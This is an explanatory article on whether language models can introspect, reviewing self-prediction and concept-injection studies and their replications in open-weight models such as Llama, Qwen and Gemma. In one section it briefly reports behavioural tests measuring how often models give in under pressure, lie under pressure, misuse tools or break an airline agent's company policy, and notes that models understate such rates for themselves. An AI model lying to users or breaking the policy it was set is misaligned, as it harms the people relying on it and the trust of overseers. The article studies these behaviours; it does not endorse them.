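# Reproducing language-model introspection findings in open-weight models

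## What the introspection tests ask, and why open weights matter

Language-model introspection is the supposed ability of a language model to report on its own workings rather than repeat what its training text says about such systems. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and readily talk about their own thoughts and motives when asked. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out whether any of this talk reflects what happens inside the models, and much of the discussion concerns two results. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Anthropic's Claude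 Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed and correctly named a concept that the experimenter had inserted into their internal activity.

GPT-4o and Claude are closed models, so only their developers can look inside them. Outside researchers have therefore tried to reproduce the two results in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, the Mistral models and the Allen Institute's OLMo. The evidence so far is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

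### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds its own result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of entries per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Anything a layer or a researcher adds to it stays there until a later layer removes it. The numbers a model computes as it runs, including those in the residual stream, are called its activations.

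After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws a token from them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Logits hold more information than the output text. If an intervention raises the probability of "yes" from 1% to 10%, a person reading the answers will still see "no" nine times in ten.

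Layers also contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on it, and a value, which is the content they receive. The software stores both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out that this cache acts as a hidden state within a conversation. A model can carry a concept forward in the cache even if the concept never appears in the text.

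### Training, fine-tuning and steering

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, which sets its parameters, the fixed numbers inside the layers. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, keeps the original parameters and trains a small add-on to them.

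Activation steering changes no parameters at all. The researcher alters the activations while the model runs, which, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), usually takes less data than fine-tuning and little computing power. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the basic rule as

h̃ = h + αv

where h is the activation at some layer and token, v is the vector to add, and α is the strength.

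A toy model with a residual stream of three numbers shows how this works. Suppose the prompt "Tell me about bread" produces the activation (1, 3, 2) at some layer, and the average activation with other words in place of "bread" is (1, 2, 0). Subtracting gives a concept vector for bread, v = (0, 1, 2). While the model answers an unrelated question, its activation at that layer is h = (4, −1, 1). With α = 2, the researcher adds (0, 2, 4) and gets (4, 1, 5). If a larger third number raises the logit for "bread", the model becomes much more likely to output that word. The arithmetic is the same in real models, though their vectors have thousands of entries and later layers transform them further.

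A steered model therefore tends to mention bread whether or not it has noticed anything odd, so a test of introspection must require more than a mention of bread.

### Two kinds of test

In a self-prediction test, the researcher describes a prompt and asks the model about a property of the answer it would give. For example, Binder and colleagues give the sentence opening "Early in 1931, the" and ask for the second character of the model's completion. If the model would complete it with "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct answer is "i". They ask for a property because a model asked for the whole completion could ignore the framing and just complete the sentence. They also forbid the model to reason in writing first. The researcher then runs the original prompt in a separate conversation and compares the result with the prediction. A good score could still come from patterns that anyone could learn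 from the model's past answers, so the researcher fine-tunes a second model on those answers and has it make the same predictions. The evidence for introspection is the self-prediction advantage, which is how much more accurately the first model predicts its own answers than the second model does.

In concept injection, the researcher instead adds a concept vector to the model's residual stream, tells the model that someone may have injected a thought, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The researcher knows the right answer because they chose the concept. Trials with no injection show how often the model claims to detect a thought anyway.

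### Why a fluent self-report proves nothing by itself

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Its reply described six steps, including brainstorming, picturing the savanna, and a last step in which it supposedly "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the rhythm. The model cannot read aloud, and this version did no hidden drafting before it replied. The steps describe well how a person might write a poem, and the training data contains many such descriptions.

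Even a true self-report may not come from introspection. Lindsey notes that a model that describes itself as a transformer may have learned to say so in training. Even when Claude correctly names an injected concept, Lindsey is suspicious of the rest of the answer. For example, a remark that the thought felt "overly intense" may be embellishment that the prompt invited.

### What counts as introspection

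Discussions of introspection usually start with privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with hunger: you know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. Researchers disagree about how much privileged access a model must show.

Comșa and Shanahan define introspection leniently. A self-report counts if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the state to the report. For example, Gemini is not told its temperature setting, but the setting affects how random its sentences are, and the model can sometimes read them and correctly conclude that the temperature is low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection. They don't accept the six-step account of writing the elephant poem, because nothing suggests that those steps caused the report.

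Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now report a fever correctly, and the fever caused the reading, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than a third party could get it with the same amount of computation or less. Anyone can guess Gemini's sampling temperature by reading its sentences, so Gemini's report of that temperature doesn't count as introspection under their definition.

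They also ran the temperature task on two GPT and two Gemini models, at settings from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, and they reported a low one when asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged its own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. This is a fairly bad result for the temperature example even under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires the report to be accurate.

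Binder and colleagues define introspection by where the knowledge comes from. A model M1 introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" does not count as introspection, since the training data or the prompt probably contains it. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" counts only if nothing in the training data hinted at it, as many corrections of wrong products would. Giving M2 the complete training data of a model like GPT-4o is impractical, so the experiment gives it examples of M1's behaviour instead, which Binder and colleagues assume is roughly as good.

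In practice, Binder's group and Song's group both compare a model with an outsider who has the same evidence, but their definitions differ on one point. An outsider who wants to know how M1 would complete a sentence can just run M1 on it, which takes little computation and is nearly always right. Taken literally, the clause about computation in Song's definition would therefore seem to exclude self-prediction, although Song and colleagues cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged self-access.

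Lindsey prefers the definition by Song and colleagues, and would call what Binder's group measured self-modelling, because it concerns facts about what a model would do and not a state it is in at the time. For a report to show introspective awareness, Lindsey sets four conditions:

1. Accuracy: the report is correct.
2. Grounding: a different internal state would have led to a different report.
3. Internality: the influence runs inside the model, not through words it has already written.
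4. Metacognitive representation: the model has registered the state as a state of its own before it describes it.

The fourth condition is the hardest. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may well answer "I am thinking about love", and the stimulation alone would explain the answer. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a better test, because the injected vector promotes "love" rather than "yes". But injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Its reports of injection would then be true and have the right cause, which is all Comșa and Shanahan require, but they would not come from the model recognizing the injected thought. Lindsey concedes that the Claude experiments support the fourth condition only indirectly.

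### What outsiders can still run

Concept injection requires write access to the residual stream. Anthropic's public interface doesn't let users read activations or add to them, so outsiders could not have rerun the Claude experiment even while the models were available. Anthropic has since retired all nine production models in Lindsey's study from its own platforms. *Model deprecations* gives the retirement dates as 15 June 2026 for Opus 4 and 5 August 2026 for Opus 4.1. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of the service set their own dates, so a model may remain available longer there. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights and hopes to make old models available again. It lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement.

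GPT-4o was more accessible, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads example prompts with the desired answers, chooses a base model and gets back the name of a customised model to query. That is enough for a self-prediction test, which needs only text, but the guide describes no way to download the weights or inspect activations. OpenAI does not disclose its training method, whereas Binder and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA, so a comparison of the two models also compares two training methods. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its answers by self-simulation, internally computing its answer and then a property of that answer. Testing this directly would require inspecting the activations, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-4o.

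This route is closing too. Binder and colleagues used the GPT-4o version of 13 May 2024, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026 (*Deprecations*). OpenAI says two later versions will remain available until 14 January 2027. The company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and nobody will be able to start a fine-tuning job from 6 January 2027. As of early December 2026, an existing customer could still attempt a similar experiment on a later version of GPT-4o for about another month.

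Researchers can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely. They can also read every layer, add vectors at any layer, edit the cache, and inspect logits as well as text. But replicating a Claude experiment in Llama tests a different model. If Llama fails to detect injections, it may lack an ability that Claude had, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or injection strength. Success in Llama would show that the effect is not unique to Claude, but it would not confirm the rate that Lindsey measured.

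### Three things called replication

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting them in a new study with its own data. Outsiders cannot reproduce the Claude result in this sense. The work they do instead is often called replication, a term that covers at least three activities.

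The most direct test of whether an effect transfers is to run the same protocol on a different model, using the same prompt, method for computing concept vectors and scoring on Qwen instead of Claude. But activations differ in size from model to model, so adding a concept vector at strength 2 may perturb Qwen more or less than it does Claude.

A replication can also change the protocol. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports replicating Lindsey's core finding in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but the experimenters inject the concept only while the model processes the first turn of the conversation, and switch the injection off before they ask about it. They also measure the probability of "yes" instead of collecting written answers. The timing makes the test stricter, because the first reply is already fixed and the model cannot infer the injection from its own steered words. The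 measurement is more lenient, since vgel and colleagues report that the model will almost certainly answer "no" to a plain question, while the probability of "yes" rises slightly.

Other studies, such as the temperature experiments, test the claim of privileged access by different means. *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts Binder's result with a study that compared models' stated judgments of grammar with the probabilities they assign to sentences. That study found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. This result weakens the general case for privileged access, but it doesn't show whether Claude detected its injections.

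The literature does not consistently separate direct replication from conceptual replication. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses "replicate" both for early work on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and for a study by Lederman and Mahowald that also tested a rival explanation, that a steered model merely finds the text in front of it unusual. *Latent Introspection* and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which applies Lindsey's four criteria to open models, both build on the Claude work but measure different things. FORRT's *Direct replication*, a research-methods glossary entry, finds no clear line between direct and conceptual replication and recommends discussing how a study differs from its target and what the difference implies for the result. In concept injection studies, the relevant differences are the model, where and for how long the concept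 is injected, how the question is worded, and what the researchers count as a "yes".

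## Self-prediction in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B

The original self-prediction experiment already included an open-weight model. Binder and colleagues, who posted their paper in October 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 alongside Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The introduction lists it as Llama-3-70B, but a footnote gives the version as 3.1. Llama did about as well as GPT-4o on the main test but clearly worse on some of the follow-up tests. Most of those results are in the appendix.

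### How the experiment works

Suppose researchers ask a model, with the temperature at 0, for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and it answers "Togo". When they then ask what the second character of its answer would be, the correct prediction is "o". The model must answer immediately, because if it could write "Togo" first, it would only have to copy the second letter.

Each fine-tuning example pairs one such question with its correct answer. Binder and colleagues trained each model on about 30,000 examples, going through the data once. The examples came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries or colours, and dilemmas about wealth and power. The researchers tested the models on six other datasets, including sequences of animals, dilemmas about short-term gain, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Because the fine-tuning data had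 no animal sequences, a model could not have memorised from it which animal it would name.

The properties include the first, second or third character or word of the answer, whether the answer starts with a vowel, and whether a number is even. For multiple-choice questions, the model has to say whether it would choose one of certain options, or whether it would choose, for example, the more wealth-seeking one.

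Some of these properties are easy to guess. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" will be right 80% of the time, without any information about the particular prompt. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each score with the accuracy of always guessing the model's most common answer for that dataset and property.

Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. Training raised accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. However, the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted every refusal as a wrong prediction, so part of the gain may come from the models learning to answer at all rather than predicting themselves better.

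### Prediction by another model

The comparison with a second model largely avoids this problem, since both models get the same training. To test Llama, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on Llama's answers, using the same number and mix of examples. They took those answers from Llama after its self-prediction training, because that training slightly changes how it behaves. If anything, this should help GPT-4o, because it trains on the same behaviour it has to predict.

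| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model | Self-prediction advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) | 12.8 points |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) | 13.7 points |

GPT-4o and Llama each predict their own behavior better than the other model does, so the advantage can't simply come from one of them being better at prediction. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points, and none on the six training datasets.

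More examples of Llama's behaviour apparently would not close the gap between GPT-4o and Llama. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, then stayed flat up to 30,000. But its accuracy with 30,000 examples was 35.1%, while the main result for what seems to be the same comparison is 31.8%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With the higher figure, Llama's advantage would be about 13 points instead of 17, which is still large, but the discrepancy matters to anyone trying to reproduce the number.

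The wording of the questions may also have put the second model at a disadvantage, because it was asked what "you" would answer when the correct answers came from a different model. Binder and colleagues reran one pair, GPT-4o predicting GPT-4, with "another model" in place of "you". Accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%, so the change in wording made little difference.

### Calibration

The training examples contain only the answer a model gives at temperature 0, not the probabilities of its other answers. If a trained model can predict those probabilities, it must get the information from somewhere else.

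Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" in 70% of its answers, and a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1 and measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies in percentage points. For the second character of an animal's name, Llama's gap was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after it. The gap after cross-prediction training was 21.3. This result is harder to dismiss than the accuracy scores, because the training data contained no frequencies to learn from.

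GPT-4o showed the calibration advantage on all four properties tested, while Llama showed it clearly on two, the first word and the second character. On questions about ethical stance, Llama's self-predictions were worse calibrated than the cross-predictions (a gap of 25.3 against 19.5). On questions about which options it would choose, training narrowed its gap only from 14.0 to 12.9.

### Changing the model's behaviour

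In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict its own answers and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data included no questions about hypothetical answers. They then checked whether the model's predictions matched its new or old answers on held-out prompts where the two differed. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should keep predicting the old answers.

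GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more uniform and therefore easier to predict, but the result survived a correction for this. Llama's averages, 30.4% and 19.5%, look similar. The separate properties are much less even:

| Property | Llama's predictions match its new behaviour | They match its old behaviour |
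|---|---|---|
| First word | 47.7% | 12.6% |
| Second character | 21.4% | 17.8% |
| Third character | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| Ethical stance | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Among options | 30.4% | 69.6% |

The last row is a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would have matched the new behaviour 50% of the time. Llama mostly kept predicting its old choice. Binder and colleagues describe the Llama results as weaker, and the evidence from this experiment comes mainly from GPT-4o and GPT-4. The effect was also fragile, as models trained on more than about 1,000 of Claude's answers began to lose their ability to predict their own behaviour.

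### Where self-prediction failed

Even the trained models predict little beyond the start of an answer. Llama correctly predicted the first word of its response 67.3% of the time, the second 12.2% and the third 6.1%. Its accuracy fell less steeply for characters, from 63.7% for the first to 30.0% for the third.

In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict harder properties of their own responses: the name of the main character in a story, the length of an answer, whether a film review would be positive, whether they would back down if the user said "Are you sure?", and whether their answer to an exam question would be correct. Most models failed to beat the baseline. The researchers reasonably left these properties out of the main evaluation, since they could not measure an advantage on questions that no model can answer. However, the averages near 50% therefore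 partly reflect the choice of properties that models could predict.

The training also did not improve GPT-4o's self-knowledge in general. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the self-prediction model scored 0.48, and a control model trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. The score rose clearly, from 0.26 to 0.41, only on a task that requires the model to predict its own next tokens, which is nearly the same as the training. The model showed no real improvement at spotting bias in its own answers or coordinating with copies of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) likewise reports that training a model on its own behaviour teaches narrow predictions that do not transfer broadly.

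### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest how self-prediction might work, though they did not look inside the models. For example, a model might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". When asked for the second character of its continuation, it might first compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers, just as it would if it were completing the sentence. Later layers would then pick out the "u", all before the model writes anything.

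This explanation, self-simulation, fits most of the results. A transformer produces one token at a time, and the second word of an answer depends on the first, so simulating several words at once should be much harder than simulating one. The calibration results make sense if the model computes a whole distribution over possible answers, not only the most likely one. If the model's behaviour changed, its predictions would automatically change too, because the simulation uses the same changed parameters. According to a co-author, GPT-3.5 is fairly good at repeating the answer it would give but struggles to extract a property from it, which suggests that its weakness is in the second step of self-simulation.

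More support comes from a grid in the appendix, in which Binder and colleagues scored each model's predictions against the behaviour of every model. GPT-4o, after training to predict Llama, matched Llama's behaviour 32% of the time and its own 42%. Llama, after training to predict GPT-4o, matched GPT-4o's behaviour 37% of the time and its own 45%. Neither had trained on questions about its own behaviour. The most likely explanation is that each learned to work out its own answer, read off the property, and give that as its prediction for the other model. If so, the self-prediction advantage partly measures how often the two models answer differently. It would also be weaker evidence than it first seems about what an outsider could learn from a model's record, because the outsiders in this experiment were largely basing their predictions on their own answers.

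### Does the advantage show introspection?

A commenter called Archimedes raised a related objection when Binder's group presented the work on the forum LessWrong, under the title *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*. Archimedes pointed out that a model obviously resembles itself more than it resembles another model. If you split a dataset in two and fit a linear regression and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models may well agree with each other more than with the logistic ones, but nobody would call linear regression introspective.

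Another commenter, Thane, proposed that fine-tuning merely teaches the model to drop the words "if you were asked", which leaves the question "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?" A model will tend to answer this consistently with its earlier answer, without any need for self-monitoring.

The authors replied that the result was not obvious in advance, because untrained models show little or no advantage. The grid supports this for Llama. Before any training, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted Llama's behaviour correctly about 30% of the time. This is a fair answer to the regression analogy, which does not explain why the advantage would appear only after training. It does not answer Thane, because on Thane's view untrained models lack the advantage because they have not yet learned to ignore the hypothetical.

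They also argued that the model can't just answer a reworded prompt, because it has to compute a property of its answer as well. Thane compared this to naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which models could already do. The authors accepted that self-prediction probably involves this kind of two-step reasoning. But they thought the cases differed because any sufficiently capable model could work out the name of Clinton's mother from its training data, while GPT-4o could not work out Llama's answers even after training on thousands of them.

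Finally, they defended self-simulation as a minimal form of introspection. A person can learn something about their values by imagining the trolley problem and noticing that they would pull the lever. A model that works out that it would choose the wealth-seeking option has similarly learned something about itself. The two sides now largely agreed on what the models might be doing, but disagreed on whether to call it introspection. Thane suggested that asking about longer responses would be a better test. A model with real knowledge of its tastes should be able to predict that it would pan a violent film without composing the review first. One of the authors agreed that longer responses would be a good test, but film reviews were among the cases where self-prediction had already failed.

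*Can LLMs Introspect? (2026)*, a later critique, also notes that a model could pass the test by self-simulation. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* lists self-prediction among the abilities that suggest introspection, but adds that most earlier work did not examine activations and so left open how a model's claims about itself relate to its internal states. Self-simulation alone would probably not meet all four of Lindsey's conditions for introspective awareness. If the model computes "Fuji" and reads off the "u", its answer is accurate and depends on something inside it that it never wrote down, which largely meets the first three. But the fourth requires the model to register a state as its own, and to answer "u" it only needs to represent "Fuji" as the next word, not as the word that it would say.

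## Later tests of self-knowledge in open models

Blandfort and Pawar came closest to rerunning Binder's experiment on open models. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 questions about hypothetical answers, then tested each model on types of questions that were not in its training data.

| Model | Always guessing the most common answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
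| Qwen3 30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Open models from four developers can learn to predict their own answers. Unlike Binder's models, Gemma and DeepSeek also clearly beat the guessing baseline before any training. Newer models may already have some of this ability, or their answers may be easier to work out from the prompt.

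However, these figures compare each model only with its own untrained version. They can't show a self-prediction advantage without a second model trained on the same answers. Studies with related designs provide evidence on this advantage, but their results conflict. The studies differ in task, model size, how similar the two models are, and what the second model is shown, and each of these differences seems to matter.

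### One answer or a general habit

People who rely on a model often care more about its habits, such as how often it gives in when a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, than about its answer to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar measured such habits with nine behavioural tests, which also covered discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They tested six small to mid-sized models, plus three frontier models with and without reasoning. Some models were open, such as Llama 3.3 70B, and others were closed, such as GPT-5.5. The averages below cover both.

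One test measured how often Llama abandons a correct exam answer under pressure in each subject. Llama's estimate of its own rate was 0% for every subject. The average rate of the other models was a better predictor of Llama's measured rate, with a correlation of +0.37 across subjects.

The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour over all nine tests. For the first column of results, the models saw only a description of the situation, and for the second, they saw the exact test questions.

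| Source of the prediction | Description only | Exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Average of what other models say about themselves | +0.10 | +0.35 |

The +0.35 isn't quite comparable with one model's +0.24, because averaging several models' answers removes noise. But Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they contained almost no information specific to that model. Yet models did differ in their behaviour on at least some tests. In the tests of whether an airline-booking agent breaks company policy, most of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was not shared with other models.

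The word "you" had one clear effect. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models shown only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Binder-style training improved this kind of self-knowledge only slightly. The Llama model that rose from 45.8% to 73.6% on single answers went from +0.18 to +0.19 on habits, and Qwen went from +0.13 to +0.20. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that self-simulation can work for a single answer but not for habits, because no single pass through the model represents how often it would give in across hundreds of conversations. They did not examine the models' internals.

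The same distinction might explain a conflict between two studies that both used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions. For each target model, they trained both Qwen and Llama on the same 12,642 examples of the target's behaviour to predict how its answer would change without the hint. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, 25.3 points more often than Llama predicted Qwen's (58.1%). Llama predicted its own answers correctly 63.8% of the time, 7.1 points more often than Qwen predicted Llama's (56.7%). Without this training, Qwen scored only 8.9%.

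Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, also asked models whether a change to the prompt would change their behaviour, but drew the behaviour mostly from real user conversations. An AI agent looked for odd responses and edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. Each experiment yielded a yes-or-no question for the model. The correct answer was yes if the edit shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it shifted the rate by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discarded the cases in between.

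Both models trained on the same 23,944 questions about each target, then answered 1,497 new questions about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained predictors matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the targets and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, so much of what the small models learned was probably available to any capable reader.

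Karvonen and colleagues say they don't know why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. Privileged access may be fragile. They point out that Binder's group found no advantage when it tested GPT-4o and Llama 70B on questions about hints. A wider range of behaviour may also require more training, because a model must first learn how the target generally behaves before it can pick up any private signal.

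Self-simulation is another possible explanation. A model can predict its answer without the hint by answering the exam question as if the hint were absent, which takes only one letter. To predict whether new parameter names would remove an error from a long explanation, it would have to simulate the whole explanation, probably several times. Self-simulation should therefore help much more with the hints. This fits the results from the two 8-billion-parameter models, but it does not explain why Binder found no advantage on hints.

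### How similar the two models are

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity between models by comparing each model with closely related ones. They tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of the OLMo models differ only in the random seed used for training.

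The researchers did no fine-tuning. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's direct preference for the first sentence is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P(S) is the probability that the model assigns to sentence S. For the stated preference, ΔMeta, they asked which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the log probabilities of the possible replies "1" and "2". If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a similar model.

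The researchers found no sign of introspection. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough for a useful comparison, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The correlation was only about 0.03 higher within a model than between unrelated models, and this gap reversed once the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, also found no within-model advantage on any of its four datasets. All the models judged grammar well above chance, so confusion about the questions alone doesn't explain the results.

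The near-identical OLMo models provide a weak test of self-knowledge. Their direct preferences were so alike that even a model with perfect access to its own probabilities would describe the other almost as well as itself. Comparisons with less closely related models were better able to show whether a model describes itself more accurately than it describes others, and they found no such advantage either.

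This result doesn't contradict Binder's, because Binder's models also showed little self-knowledge before training. But Song and colleagues point out that Binder's group did not control for similarity between models. If a model similar to Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same data, could predict Llama's behavior as well as Llama itself can, there would be little evidence that Llama has privileged access.

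One experiment by Li and colleagues includes such related models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many directions, or features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of text, such as city names. Li and colleagues took features from Llama 3.1 8B and trained that model and four others to describe what each feature responds to, inserting the feature's vector into the input of the model being trained in place of a word.

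For features held back from training, another AI model rated the descriptions against existing labels on a scale up to 100. The score is 100 times the correlation between the real activity and the activity predicted from the description. The researchers also tried whole activations, which the training did not include.

| Model that writes the descriptions | Similarity of its activations to the target's | New features | Whole activations |
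|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their features. However, the older Llama 3 8B did just as well as the target model. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma 2 9B itself and 34.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Every model also receives the vector it has to describe, so the target has no private information. The target and its close relatives seem to have an advantage because they encode information in the same way, while Qwen has to learn a different encoding. Li and colleagues also suggest that similar activations account for the better descriptions.

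The advantage is largest when training data is scarce. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, and Qwen reached 24% to 66%. For this task at least, the advantage appears with little training data, which is some evidence against the idea that Karvonen's models needed more data.

A third experiment is harder to explain by a shared code alone. Li and colleagues replaced part of Qwen's activations on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", then trained Qwen and Llama to predict how Qwen's output would change. Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself when it was trained without access to the replacement activations, so more than half of its lead over Llama doesn't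 depend on that access. That part of the lead looks more like ordinary self-prediction. Li and colleagues tried only Qwen and Llama on this task and on the hints, so a closely related model might have predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself there too.

### What the second model gets to see

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues found an advantage without any fine-tuning. They gave 18 open and closed models short profiles and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. A separate model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas.

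The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it delivers 0.1 of a possible 0.3, so G is 33%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the three best Qwen 3 models, G averaged 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with the replacements, a difference of 3.0 points (95% interval 2.1 to 3.8). For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%, a difference of 1.7 points after rounding (0.9 to 2.6). For the closed families, the difference was between 2.3 and 4.3 points.

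These differences are consistent but small. Explanations raised accuracy by at most 10.8 percentage points for any model, so the advantage for Qwen is about one more correct prediction in a hundred. About nine-tenths of the benefit came from having any plausible explanation for the same answer.

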